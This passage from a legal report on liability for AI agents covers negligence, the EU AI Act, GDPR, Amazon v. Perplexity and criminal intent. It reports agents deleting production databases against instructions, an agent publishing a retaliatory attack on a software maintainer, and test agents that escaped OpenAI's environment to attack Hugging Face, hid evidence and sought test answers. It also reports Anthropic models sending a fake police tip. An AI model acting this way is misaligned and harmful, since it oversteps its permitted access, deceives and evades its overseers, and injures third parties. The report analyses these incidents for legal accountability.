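| Inattentive approver | $20,000 | 2.5% | $50,000 | –$10,000 |
| Technical block | $5,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Block and attentive approver | $25,000 | 0.4% | $8,000 | $27,000 |

In this example the block is the best choice. Once it is in place, adding the approver would cost $20,000 but reduce expected losses by only $12,000. A victim who points to a missing approval step may therefore lose if the company had a good alternative in place.

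Companies do not know these probabilities, and juries seldom calculate them, but the formula can narrow the argument. With a $20,000 precaution and a $2 million loss, the parties need only argue about whether the precaution would have reduced the yearly risk by more than one percentage point. Test results and records of near misses would help answer that.

The loss in the formula must include harm to other people, not only the company's own losses.

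### The harm that remains

Even with an attentive approver, the agent causes an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The victims bear that loss under negligence law, because the company was careful, but the company would pay for it under strict liability. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger.

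Strict liability would not change the company's decision about the approval step, which is worth adding under either rule. It could change whether the company runs the agent at all, a point that the economist Steven Shavell developed in 1980. Suppose the agent earns $25,000 a year before the cost of the approval step:

- **Under negligence**, the company pays $20,000 for the step and keeps $5,000, so it runs the agent.
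- **Under strict liability**, it also pays an average of $10,000 to victims and loses $5,000, so it does not.

Strict liability gives the better result in this example because the agent costs more than it earns once everyone's losses are counted. In negligence cases, courts look at how a company carried out an activity and seldom ask whether it should have done less of it, partly because they would have to judge the value of the whole activity.

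The amount of activity matters especially for agents because companies can copy them cheaply. If businesses ran 1,000 agents like this one, all with attentive approvers, the agents would cause about five $2 million losses a year without anyone being careless.

The argument for strict liability is weaker if an agent greatly benefits people who do not pay for it. An agent that finds errors in hospital records might benefit patients by far more than it earns its operator, and strict liability could lead the operator to switch it off. Victims can sometimes take precautions too, such as keeping backups, and may be less likely to if they expect full compensation.

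### What a careful company can foresee

Negligence law requires precautions only against foreseeable harm, and operators can truthfully say that they did not expect an agent's exact actions. *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows how British courts treat harm that happens in an unexpected way. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked or dropped a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the boy won.

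In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten liquid. The heat set off a chemical change that nobody then knew about, and the liquid erupted over a worker. He lost his case because the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, which was foreseeable.

Whether harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes the danger. Any harm would be foreseeable if the danger were described as "the agent will do something harmful", but none would be if the description were as narrow as "the agent will find this token in this file and delete this database". A sensible description includes the power the operator gave the agent and the usual way such power causes damage, such as "a coding agent with access to live data may delete it".

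According to Yao, the legal scholar Anat Lior argues that alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people wanted, are foreseeable as a class even when the particular failure is not. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but says it does not settle how to divide blame among several parties. Lior's argument also does not establish which precaution an operator should take.

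Companies can foresee more kinds of failure as accidents become public. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. Since then, a company could hardly call such a deletion unforeseeable. *Doughty* would help an operator only with a new kind of failure, and probably only the first time it happened.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The accident at PocketOS, which makes car rental software, came nine months after the one at Replit. According to Brinsa, the coding agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it used the stray access token to delete the production database. The backups, stored close to the database, were lost too.

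PocketOS had written safety rules, but nothing prevented the agent from breaking them. Several ordinary precautions might have prevented or reduced the loss.

| Missing precaution | Who could have added it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping powerful tokens out of files the agent can read | PocketOS | The agent finds no token |
| A token that cannot delete production data | PocketOS, if the platform offers such tokens | The platform refuses the deletion |
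| A confirmation step for deleting a volume | The cloud platform | A person has a chance to stop it |
| Backups in a separate place | PocketOS, perhaps with the platform's help | The company restores its data |

If a car rental business that lost its bookings sued PocketOS, the business's best argument would be that PocketOS should have kept separate backups. Companies kept them long before AI agents existed, because employees also delete things by accident and hard drives fail. Separate backups cost little compared with the loss of a whole database, and they work even if nobody can predict what an agent will do.

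The token is harder to judge, because PocketOS might not have known that the file contained it or that it could delete a volume. But companies can search their files for stray passwords before they let an agent read them, and the search is more worthwhile when the agent reads quickly and widely. PocketOS could reasonably ask the cloud platform to share the blame for the missing confirmation step.

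### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent's operator, who later came forward, had reportedly given it very few instructions and let it find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog. Nobody reviewed the post before the agent published it.

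This operator needed a different precaution than PocketOS did. The operator had given the agent permission to blog, so the agent did not have to find a password or break into anything. Narrower permissions would have helped only if they distinguished posts about software from posts about people. The operator could have set a simple rule that a human must read any post that names someone.

Following such a rule would have taken the operator only a few minutes per post, while a false accusation can damage someone's career. This kind of harm was also foreseeable. Maintainers often reject contributions, and an agent with a blog and instructions to respond might respond badly. People have long written angry blog posts about rejections, so the operator could have foreseen the risk even if nobody had seen an agent retaliate like this before.

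Yao would consider how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether the operator ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer might still be mainly responsible if its system let agents publish damaging claims without review. Shambaugh would also need a legal claim, probably defamation, which requires a false statement of fact and, in American law, some degree of fault.

Article 26 would not have covered either incident, because repairing software and writing a blog are not on the high-risk list. The Act's duties for deployers also do not apply to someone who runs an agent for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

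### Yao's "Reasonable Agent"

Yao proposes a four-part "Reasonable Agent" standard for judging whether an agent's design keeps people informed and in control at risky moments.

| Part | What it requires | In the flight-booking example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint verification gates | The agent describes a high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it | It asks before it cancels a booking |
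| Epistemic transparency | The agent shows its sources and its uncertainty when someone may rely on its advice | It links to the airline's refund rules |
| Runtime grounding | The system checks during a long task that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal | It pauses after 50 actions and asks whether to continue |
| Forensic logging | The company keeps records that nobody can secretly alter | It can show why the agent cancelled a room |

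High-risk actions include any that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant sums or have legal consequences. A gate on such actions would have applied to the deletion at PocketOS and to the post in Shambaugh's case. A user who knowingly turns the gates off may have to bear more of the loss, but Yao would not let that choice excuse false accusations against someone else, which is fair because the person accused never agreed to the risk.

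Yao wrote the standard for developers, but much of it suits operators too. The travel company decides which actions need approval, and it may control the logs. Yao would place the logging duty on whichever company controls the recording and let courts draw conclusions against that company if the records were missing. This would give companies a better reason to keep logs than Article 26 does, because a company that deleted them could lose a lawsuit.

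The standard is practical because a judge can check whether an agent had a confirmation step without understanding how its model works. But a confirmation step may still be useless. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests or be overwhelmed by displays of uncertainty, and that nobody has yet tested the standard in practice. A court that checked only for the four features would reward the inattentive approver in the earlier example, so it should also ask how often the agent requested approval and how often anyone refused.

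### When industry practice becomes the standard

Courts often compare a defendant with the rest of its industry. Yao notes that two leading coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already have approval systems for riskier operations, such as running certain commands. An operator that switched off such a system without a good reason would have trouble showing it was careful. But these controls mostly deal with technical risks and might not stop an agent from promising money or insulting a stranger.

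Following common practice is not always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat companies supplied radios, but Judge Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. An operator therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors also let agents delete data without confirmation.

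Courts could treat halt controls, which stop an agent mid-task, much as Hand treated radios. A court might reasonably expect even a small hotel to know how to switch off its agent and to have someone available to do it. If software suppliers begin to sell good halt controls cheaply, the burden in Hand's formula will fall and courts can expect more of operators.

A halt control is useful against an agent that sends hundreds of wrong invoices over an afternoon, but it would not have saved the database at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

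## Which uses of an agent are off limits?

Some uses of an agent are illegal, however well it works and whatever precautions the operator takes. Developers forbid other uses by contract, and a website's owner may refuse access to an agent even when a customer has sent it.

### The AI Act's bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices. The bans have applied since February 2025 and cover companies that use an AI system as well as those that supply it. The fine for a breach can be up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The table lists some of the bans that an ordinary company's agent could breach.

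| Banned practice | Possible breach | What the ban leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in a way likely to cause significant harm | A sales agent invents a deadline to push a customer into a ruinous loan | Honest persuasion |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty in a way likely to cause significant harm | An agent picks out people in debt and steers them into worse debt | Ordinary advertising to the same people |
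| Scoring people on their behaviour and penalising them in an unrelated context | An agent rejects tenants because of rude posts on social media | Checking whether they paid their earlier rent |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | An agent listens to call-centre staff to find out who is bored | Medical and safety uses |
| Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping | A research agent collects every portrait it finds online | Looking for pictures of one particular person |

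The ban on manipulation is especially relevant to agents because they choose their own methods. Suppose the travel company tells its agent to sell as much insurance as possible, and the agent starts telling elderly travellers that foreign hospitals will turn them away without it. The company didn't ask for the lie, but the ban covers deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's choices, even if that was not the objective. According to a recital, the company need not have intended the harm either. The company could argue that the Act requires "purposefully" deceptive techniques and that software has no purposes, which is close to the autonomy defence. A stronger argument would be that an unnecessary €40 policy is not significant harm.

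### Decisions that only a machine makes

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. The rule therefore already covers an agent that rejects the travel company's job applicants, although the AI Act's duties for hiring agents do not start until December 2027. It normally does not cover an agent that picks a flight, because that choice seldom has effects that significant.

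A company may still let a machine decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the contract exception so that a company could use it even where a human could have made the same decision.

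Article 22 still applies to a decision if an employee merely clicks "approve". European regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. The rule can also apply when one company calculates a score and another makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, whose scores banks used to decide on loans, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the banks drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a company that runs a ranking agent for employers could be the one making the decision, even though each employer sends its own rejections.

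### Developers' usage policies

OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as employment, credit, housing and medicine, without human review. Google's policy has a similar rule for automated decisions that could seriously damage people's rights. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires customers to have a qualified professional review advice or decisions in comparable areas before they reach consumers, and to disclose that they used AI. Anthropic also added a more detailed list of forbidden hacking activities, partly because of what agents can do. These rules bind customers even in countries that have no law like Article 22.

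Developers can respond to a breach by suspending or closing the customer's account, which could hurt an operator more than a fine. If the travel company's hiring agent and booking agent use the same account, careless use of the hiring agent could stop the company from selling tickets. Business terms also commonly require the customer to cover the developer's losses when someone sues over a forbidden use.

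A rejected applicant usually cannot enforce the policy because they have no contract with the developer, but they could cite the policy as evidence that the travel company knew it needed a human reviewer. Otherwise, enforcement depends on the developer noticing the breach. If an operator runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, the developer has no account to close, and some of these models come with no usage restrictions.

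### Amazon v. Perplexity

Suppose the traveller asks the agent to book a room through their account with a hotel chain that bans AI agents from its website. The leading American case on such conflicts between a user's permission and a website's ban is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through a user's account.

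Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the Assistant works. Comet runs on the shopper's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity built and ran the agent, so it was both the developer and the operator, and the shopper was the user.

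Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it. Amazon also claims that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon sued in November 2025, after technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed to keep Comet out.

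Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar Californian statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing under the federal act must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorisation, and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 of loss in a year.

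Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held there that a platform can revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco called the matter close but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She reasoned that Perplexity had entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

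The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold while considering Perplexity's appeal. In the appeal, the News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief for Amazon, while EFF, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win under either statute. The judges found that only the shopper's browser, not Perplexity, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. They also decided that the shopper had entered those servers with the Assistant's help, rather than Perplexity entering them by using the Assistant as its tool. The Assistant itself could not be the intruder, because the CFAA covers people and the Assistant, "however advanced", is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

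The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals. Because the CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits, they resolved any ambiguity against liability.

In the Air Canada chatbot case, the airline was responsible for the software because it was treated as part of the airline's website. Treating the software as a tool helped Perplexity in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, because the court decided that the shopper was the one using it. The two results are compatible, since Air Canada's chatbot gave the airline's own answer while Perplexity's Assistant carried out a shopper's request. McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges limited their ruling to "access" on the facts before them and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

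Many operators would get no protection from the ruling. The travel company's agent runs on the company's own servers and connects directly to hotel websites, without using a browser on the traveller's computer. That looks more like *Power Ventures*. A company that used Comet to buy its own office supplies would be in a different position, because as the user it would be the party that enters Amazon's servers. A court would still have to decide whether it had the intent that hacking law requires.

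The CFAA is a law about entering computers, and courts cannot easily turn it into a general policy on AI agents. That is why a lot depends on where the software runs. This seems odd, since a shopper would hardly notice the difference and Amazon's concerns about fraud would be much the same.

### Amazon turns to contract

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling. The court refused on 10 September, which left the ruling in place and sent the dispute back to the trial court, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

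Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If the accusation concerns how the Assistant connects to Amazon, it could be very important, because the August ruling was based on those facts.

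The Ninth Circuit had said in a footnote that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. But the customer is the party who has most clearly agreed to those terms. Amazon can block a shopper's agent or close the account, but it would presumably rather not sue its own customers. To win against the agent's operator, it might have to show that the operator had also agreed to the terms, or use another legal theory. Wilson Sonsini lists several that the court did not consider, including tortious interference (wrongly disrupting someone else's contract) and trespass to chattels (interfering with movable property such as servers).

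In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. The brokers operated the software, as he understands the facts, but RMG sent some of their requests through its own internet addresses. Amazon might likewise win on other grounds, and courts may have to examine what each agent's operator contributes.

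Goldman also worries about giving every website's terms the force of law. People might then have to check for permission before visiting each site, and could incur serious liability by accident. But websites need some legal protection from hostile traffic.

On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, without waiting for the courts. It did so after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

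### Security or advertising?

Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and scrapes data from their accounts. These concerns are reasonable for any shop, because it may struggle to tell a helpful agent from a thief if software logs in with a customer's password and behaves like a person. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and can use them only through secure storage.

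Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. FindLaw reports that Amazon disputed this and said it feared a "degraded shopping experience". The Ninth Circuit had some sympathy for Perplexity, and Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

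Both companies are probably right about each other. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle skips the sponsored ones, which costs Amazon money. An agent with access to thousands of accounts is also a security risk, whatever Amazon's motives.

Amazon's best complaint is that agents do not identify themselves, but a company whose agent identified itself could expect Amazon to block it. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But an agent that uses the customer's own account is also, in some ways, like a friend the customer sends to collect a meal.

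### Delegation rights

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a compromise called a delegation right, which is an account holder's right to have an automated proxy use privileges the account holder already has. The right is revocable, so the account holder can end the agent's access at any time. It is identity-preserving, because the agent represents the account holder and does not take over the account. It is scope-limited, because the agent may do only what the account holder is allowed to do and has authorised. It is also mode-specific, because it concerns how the account holder uses the account, by hand or through software. The right does not let the agent scrape the site or get round security checks.

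The right would restrict what websites may do with systems they own, just as other laws limit ownership. Zhang and Xu compare three ways of deciding who controls an agent's access.

| | When the website may refuse an agent | Investment | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | Whenever it likes | Users and agent companies invest too little, for fear of a later block | The website can protect its systems and other people's data |
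| User control | Not if the user has authorised the agent | Users and agent companies invest more | Agent companies ignore some of the harm that falls on others |
| Certified delegation | If the agent fails a safety standard or breaks its conditions | Companies that meet the standard can invest with confidence | The standard limits the remaining risk |

To be certified, an agent might have to keep reliable logs, collect no more data than the task needs and avoid overloading websites. A website could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated. Permission would also depend on the task, so an agent certified to compare prices would not automatically be allowed to make payments.

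### Investment and risk in the model

The argument about investment rests on what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose an agent company must spend $1 million adapting its agent to one shop's website, and the work will create $1.5 million of value. Once the company has spent the money, the shop can threaten to block the agent unless it gets half the value. The agent company would then receive $750,000 and lose $250,000, so it never does the work. Now suppose the law protects the agent's access, and the company could earn $900,000 without the shop's cooperation. Only the remaining $600,000 is left to negotiate over. If the two split it equally, the agent company receives $1.2 million, a profit of $200,000.

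Zhang and Xu's model adds the user as a third party. Each party invests, and the three then divide the gains using the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. The user and the agent company can achieve nothing without the platform under platform control, but under user control they have a fallback, and each gets an extra sixth of the fallback's value at the platform's expense. If investments stayed the same, a fallback worth $600,000 would therefore bring each of them an extra $100,000 and cost the platform $200,000.

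The agent company's investment also reduces risk, with diminishing returns. In the paper's baseline, the expected harm is 0.15 units if the company invests nothing, 0.05 if it invests one unit and 0.03 if it invests two. The company pays the full cost but gets only a third of the benefit from lower risk, so it invests too little in safety. Certification is meant to correct this by offering protected access in return for lower risk.

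Zhang and Xu then run simulations with invented inputs.

| | Ideal | Platform control | User control | Certified delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent company's investment | 1.89 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 |
| Total welfare | 10.90 | 8.78 | 8.99 | 9.86 |
| Welfare lost compared with the ideal | – | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu stress that their simulations are illustrative and do not estimate any real dispute. In a shopping scenario they name after Amazon and Perplexity, certification adds $2.8 billion a year, but this figure comes only from scaling the model to an assumed value of $50 billion a year.

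The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper defines welfare as output minus the costs of risk and investment. Under that definition, the reported figures give about 6.5 for the ideal case, not 10.9. If output is recalculated from the reported investments, welfare is about 10.8 for the ideal, 9.6 for certified delegation, 8.8 for user control and 8.6 for platform control. The ranking stays the same, but the percentages are unreliable.

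A more basic objection Amazon could raise is that the three parties in the model always reach a deal, so a platform's veto changes how they share the money but never keeps a dangerous agent out. The model therefore doesn't count the protection Amazon says it needs as a benefit of platform control. When Zhang and Xu assumed that the starting risk was higher and that only 15% of the agent company's investment went into security, platform control did better than user control in about 46% of the cases they tested.

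Certification may also need financial support. In the simulations, the standard that produced the highest welfare required more investment than was most profitable for the agent company, so Zhang and Xu suggest subsidies or reduced liability for companies that comply.

Agents that use messaging accounts would face stricter requirements than agents that compare prices, because a message thread contains other people's words and the account holder cannot consent on their behalf.

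Much would depend on who issued the certificates. Amazon understands its own systems best, but it competes with the agents it would judge and could set requirements that few rivals could meet. A government agency would be more neutral but might update its rules too slowly. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight when the platform competes with agent companies.

Senator Mark Warner's bill on consumer-facing agents contains some of the same ideas. According to The Regulatory Review, the bill would require agents to act under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from the user and to keep records of what they do. It would also direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify technical standards for authentication between agents and online platforms. Such standards would make it easier for companies to identify their agents honestly, but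 companies would have little reason to do so if websites could use that identification to block the agents.

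## Who answers when an agent breaks the criminal law?

Websites can turn away agents that respect a block, but some agents break in. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, while the laboratories were testing the models. A person who did this on purpose would have committed a crime.

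It is unusually clear who controlled these agents. A laboratory that tests its own model is both the developer and the operator, because it trains the model, sets the task, chooses the tools and can stop the run. No travel company or traveller shares the blame. If holding anyone responsible under American law is difficult here, it will be harder when several companies share control.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

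In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped OpenAI's research environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. The California Attorney General's lawsuit over the attack, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, describes hundreds of agents acting together. A Taiwanese news report on a later Senate hearing, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, puts the number at about 1,200 and adds that they tried to steal data and hide evidence of their activity.

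OpenAI says the models were trying to pass a test and reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. OpenAI had not asked them to break in, but doing so served the goal it had set. If a human worker had done the same, the employer would struggle to call it a "frolic", the legal term for an employee leaving the job to pursue their own ends.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Whether staff ignored the signs or missed them could make a large legal difference. Staff who missed them were at most careless, but those who saw them and let the tests continue may have been reckless or worse.

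Other incidents came to light afterwards. The California Attorney General lists attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health data. Agents also obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is unclear how many of those incidents affected anyone outside the company, and an agent that misbehaves only on its operator's own computers has not hacked anyone else.

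In Anthropic's best-known incident, its models sent a fake tip to police during testing, according to a company disclosure reported by Stanciuc. California makes it a crime to report an offence to the police knowing that the report is false. If nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the models sent it, nobody there knew it was false.

### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

In September 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed in November. Both filed in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it.

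| | LASST's case | California's case |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Main claims | Unfair competition, based partly on the state's computer crime law | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| What the plaintiff wants | An injunction | An injunction, an end to the nuisance, and civil penalties |
| OpenAI's reply | The case is "completely without merit" | The case appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified |

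These are civil cases, so the plaintiffs must show only that their account is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Neither case seems to have produced a ruling yet.

LASST's argument is closer to criminal law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the argument relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer "to be accessed". The second phrase fits an operator well because a company can cause an intrusion that no employee carries out, but the company must still cause it knowingly.

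*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST points out that OpenAI had disabled the agents' cyber guardrails and given them tasks that they could not solve as intended. Someone who gives an agent such a task can expect it to cheat, but that is much weaker than knowing that it will break into a particular company.

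LASST also cites California's ban on the autonomy defence, but the ban doesn't prove that any human knew about the intrusion, and OpenAI can deny that its staff knew. A judge may find it hard to distinguish that denial from the barred defence, since both depend on the agents having acted without anyone's knowledge.

Another problem for the nonprofit is that it was not itself hacked. Under section 502, the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue, so Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff. LASST sued instead under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, so the claim may survive. Hugging Face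 would receive no compensation even if LASST won.

A public nuisance in California is, roughly, something that harms health or interferes with the use of property and affects a considerable number of people. Bonta does not have to prove that the state lost anything or that OpenAI meant to hack anyone. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta can argue that OpenAI likewise knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. OpenAI can reply that an attack on one company does not affect the public, so the other incidents are very important to the state's case.

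The penalties may be modest, since the Unfair Competition Law allows at most $2,500 per violation, or $200,000 for 80 violations. The total could be much higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled about its safeguards as a separate violation. An injunction would probably matter more, because it could change how the company tests its models. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's business practices.

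Both plaintiffs need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, and the company holds most of it. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A court can order the company to produce more evidence.

### What hacking law requires

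American criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft from 1962, ranks four states of mind from the most to the least blameworthy. The table applies them to a laboratory whose agent breaks into a stranger's system during a test.

| State of mind | What it would mean here | Evidence that might prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The laboratory wanted the agent to break in | An instruction to attack the system |
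| Knowledge | It was practically certain that the agent would | Messages showing that staff watched the attack and let it continue |
| Recklessness | It consciously ignored a serious and unjustified risk | A warning about the test environment that managers overruled |
| Negligence | It should have noticed such a risk but did not | Basic checks that nobody performed |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), on which Amazon relied against Perplexity, generally requires intentional access. Its offence of reckless damage covers only people who accessed the computer intentionally. Suppose a laboratory's managers knew there was a 30% chance that an agent would escape and attack someone's computer, and ran the test anyway. That may well be reckless, but they did not intend the access, so that offence probably does not cover them.

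An operator that tells its agent to hack a computer is still guilty, just as an adult who sends a small child to steal a purse is guilty. Criminal responsibility is hard to assign only when the agent does something no human wanted.

Since a Supreme Court decision of 1909, a company has been criminally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. The court borrowed this rule from the law of vicarious liability, and it has the same limitation when the worker is software. The law can attribute an employee's state of mind to the company, but it does not currently treat an AI agent as having one.

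In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit treated the agent as the shopper's tool. OpenAI's test involved no shopper, so only OpenAI could have been the tool's user. That makes it easier to say that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, but it doesn't establish intent, because someone can use a tool without intending what it does.

### Weil's gap

According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects that an AI agent might one day do something the law would punish if a person did it, and says that "no one could be liable under current law". 葉 reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made a similar point about hacking without human intent at the Senate hearing. Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

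The gap is clearest when the laboratory has been careful. For example, a laboratory might isolate its test computers, watch every run and stop anything suspicious within minutes, but an agent could still get out by a route no expert had foreseen and copy 10,000 patient records from a hospital. The hospital then spends $400,000 on investigating the breach and warning patients. Nobody has broken the hacking law, because nobody intended the access, and a negligence claim fails because the laboratory took reasonable care. The agent itself is not liable, so the hospital bears the whole loss.

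Weil's statement is too broad if it refers to every kind of liability. When the laboratory has been careless, the hospital can sue for negligence, although courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss may hinder the claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards, broke its own policies and failed to notice escaped agents for weeks. If the state proves its case, the Hugging Face attack will not be an example of the gap, because these are all forms of ordinary carelessness.

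The gap is wider for punishment, because American law has no general crime of carelessly letting software break into a computer. A laboratory that expects to pay $400,000 after an accident might accept that as a cost of testing quickly, especially if it believes its competitors are doing the same.

### What a company knows

Large companies rarely have one employee who knows everything. At a laboratory, one engineer might know that the test environment has a security hole. Another might know that the model is running without its usual safeguards, and a third might see strange traffic leaving the network. None of them knows that an attack is under way, but someone with all three facts would.

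In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that a bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by using several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that the law required. The ruling could help prosecutors or plaintiffs who have to prove that a laboratory acted "knowingly". It is less useful under the CFAA, which requires intent, because courts have been much less willing to find that an organisation had an intention that none of its employees had.

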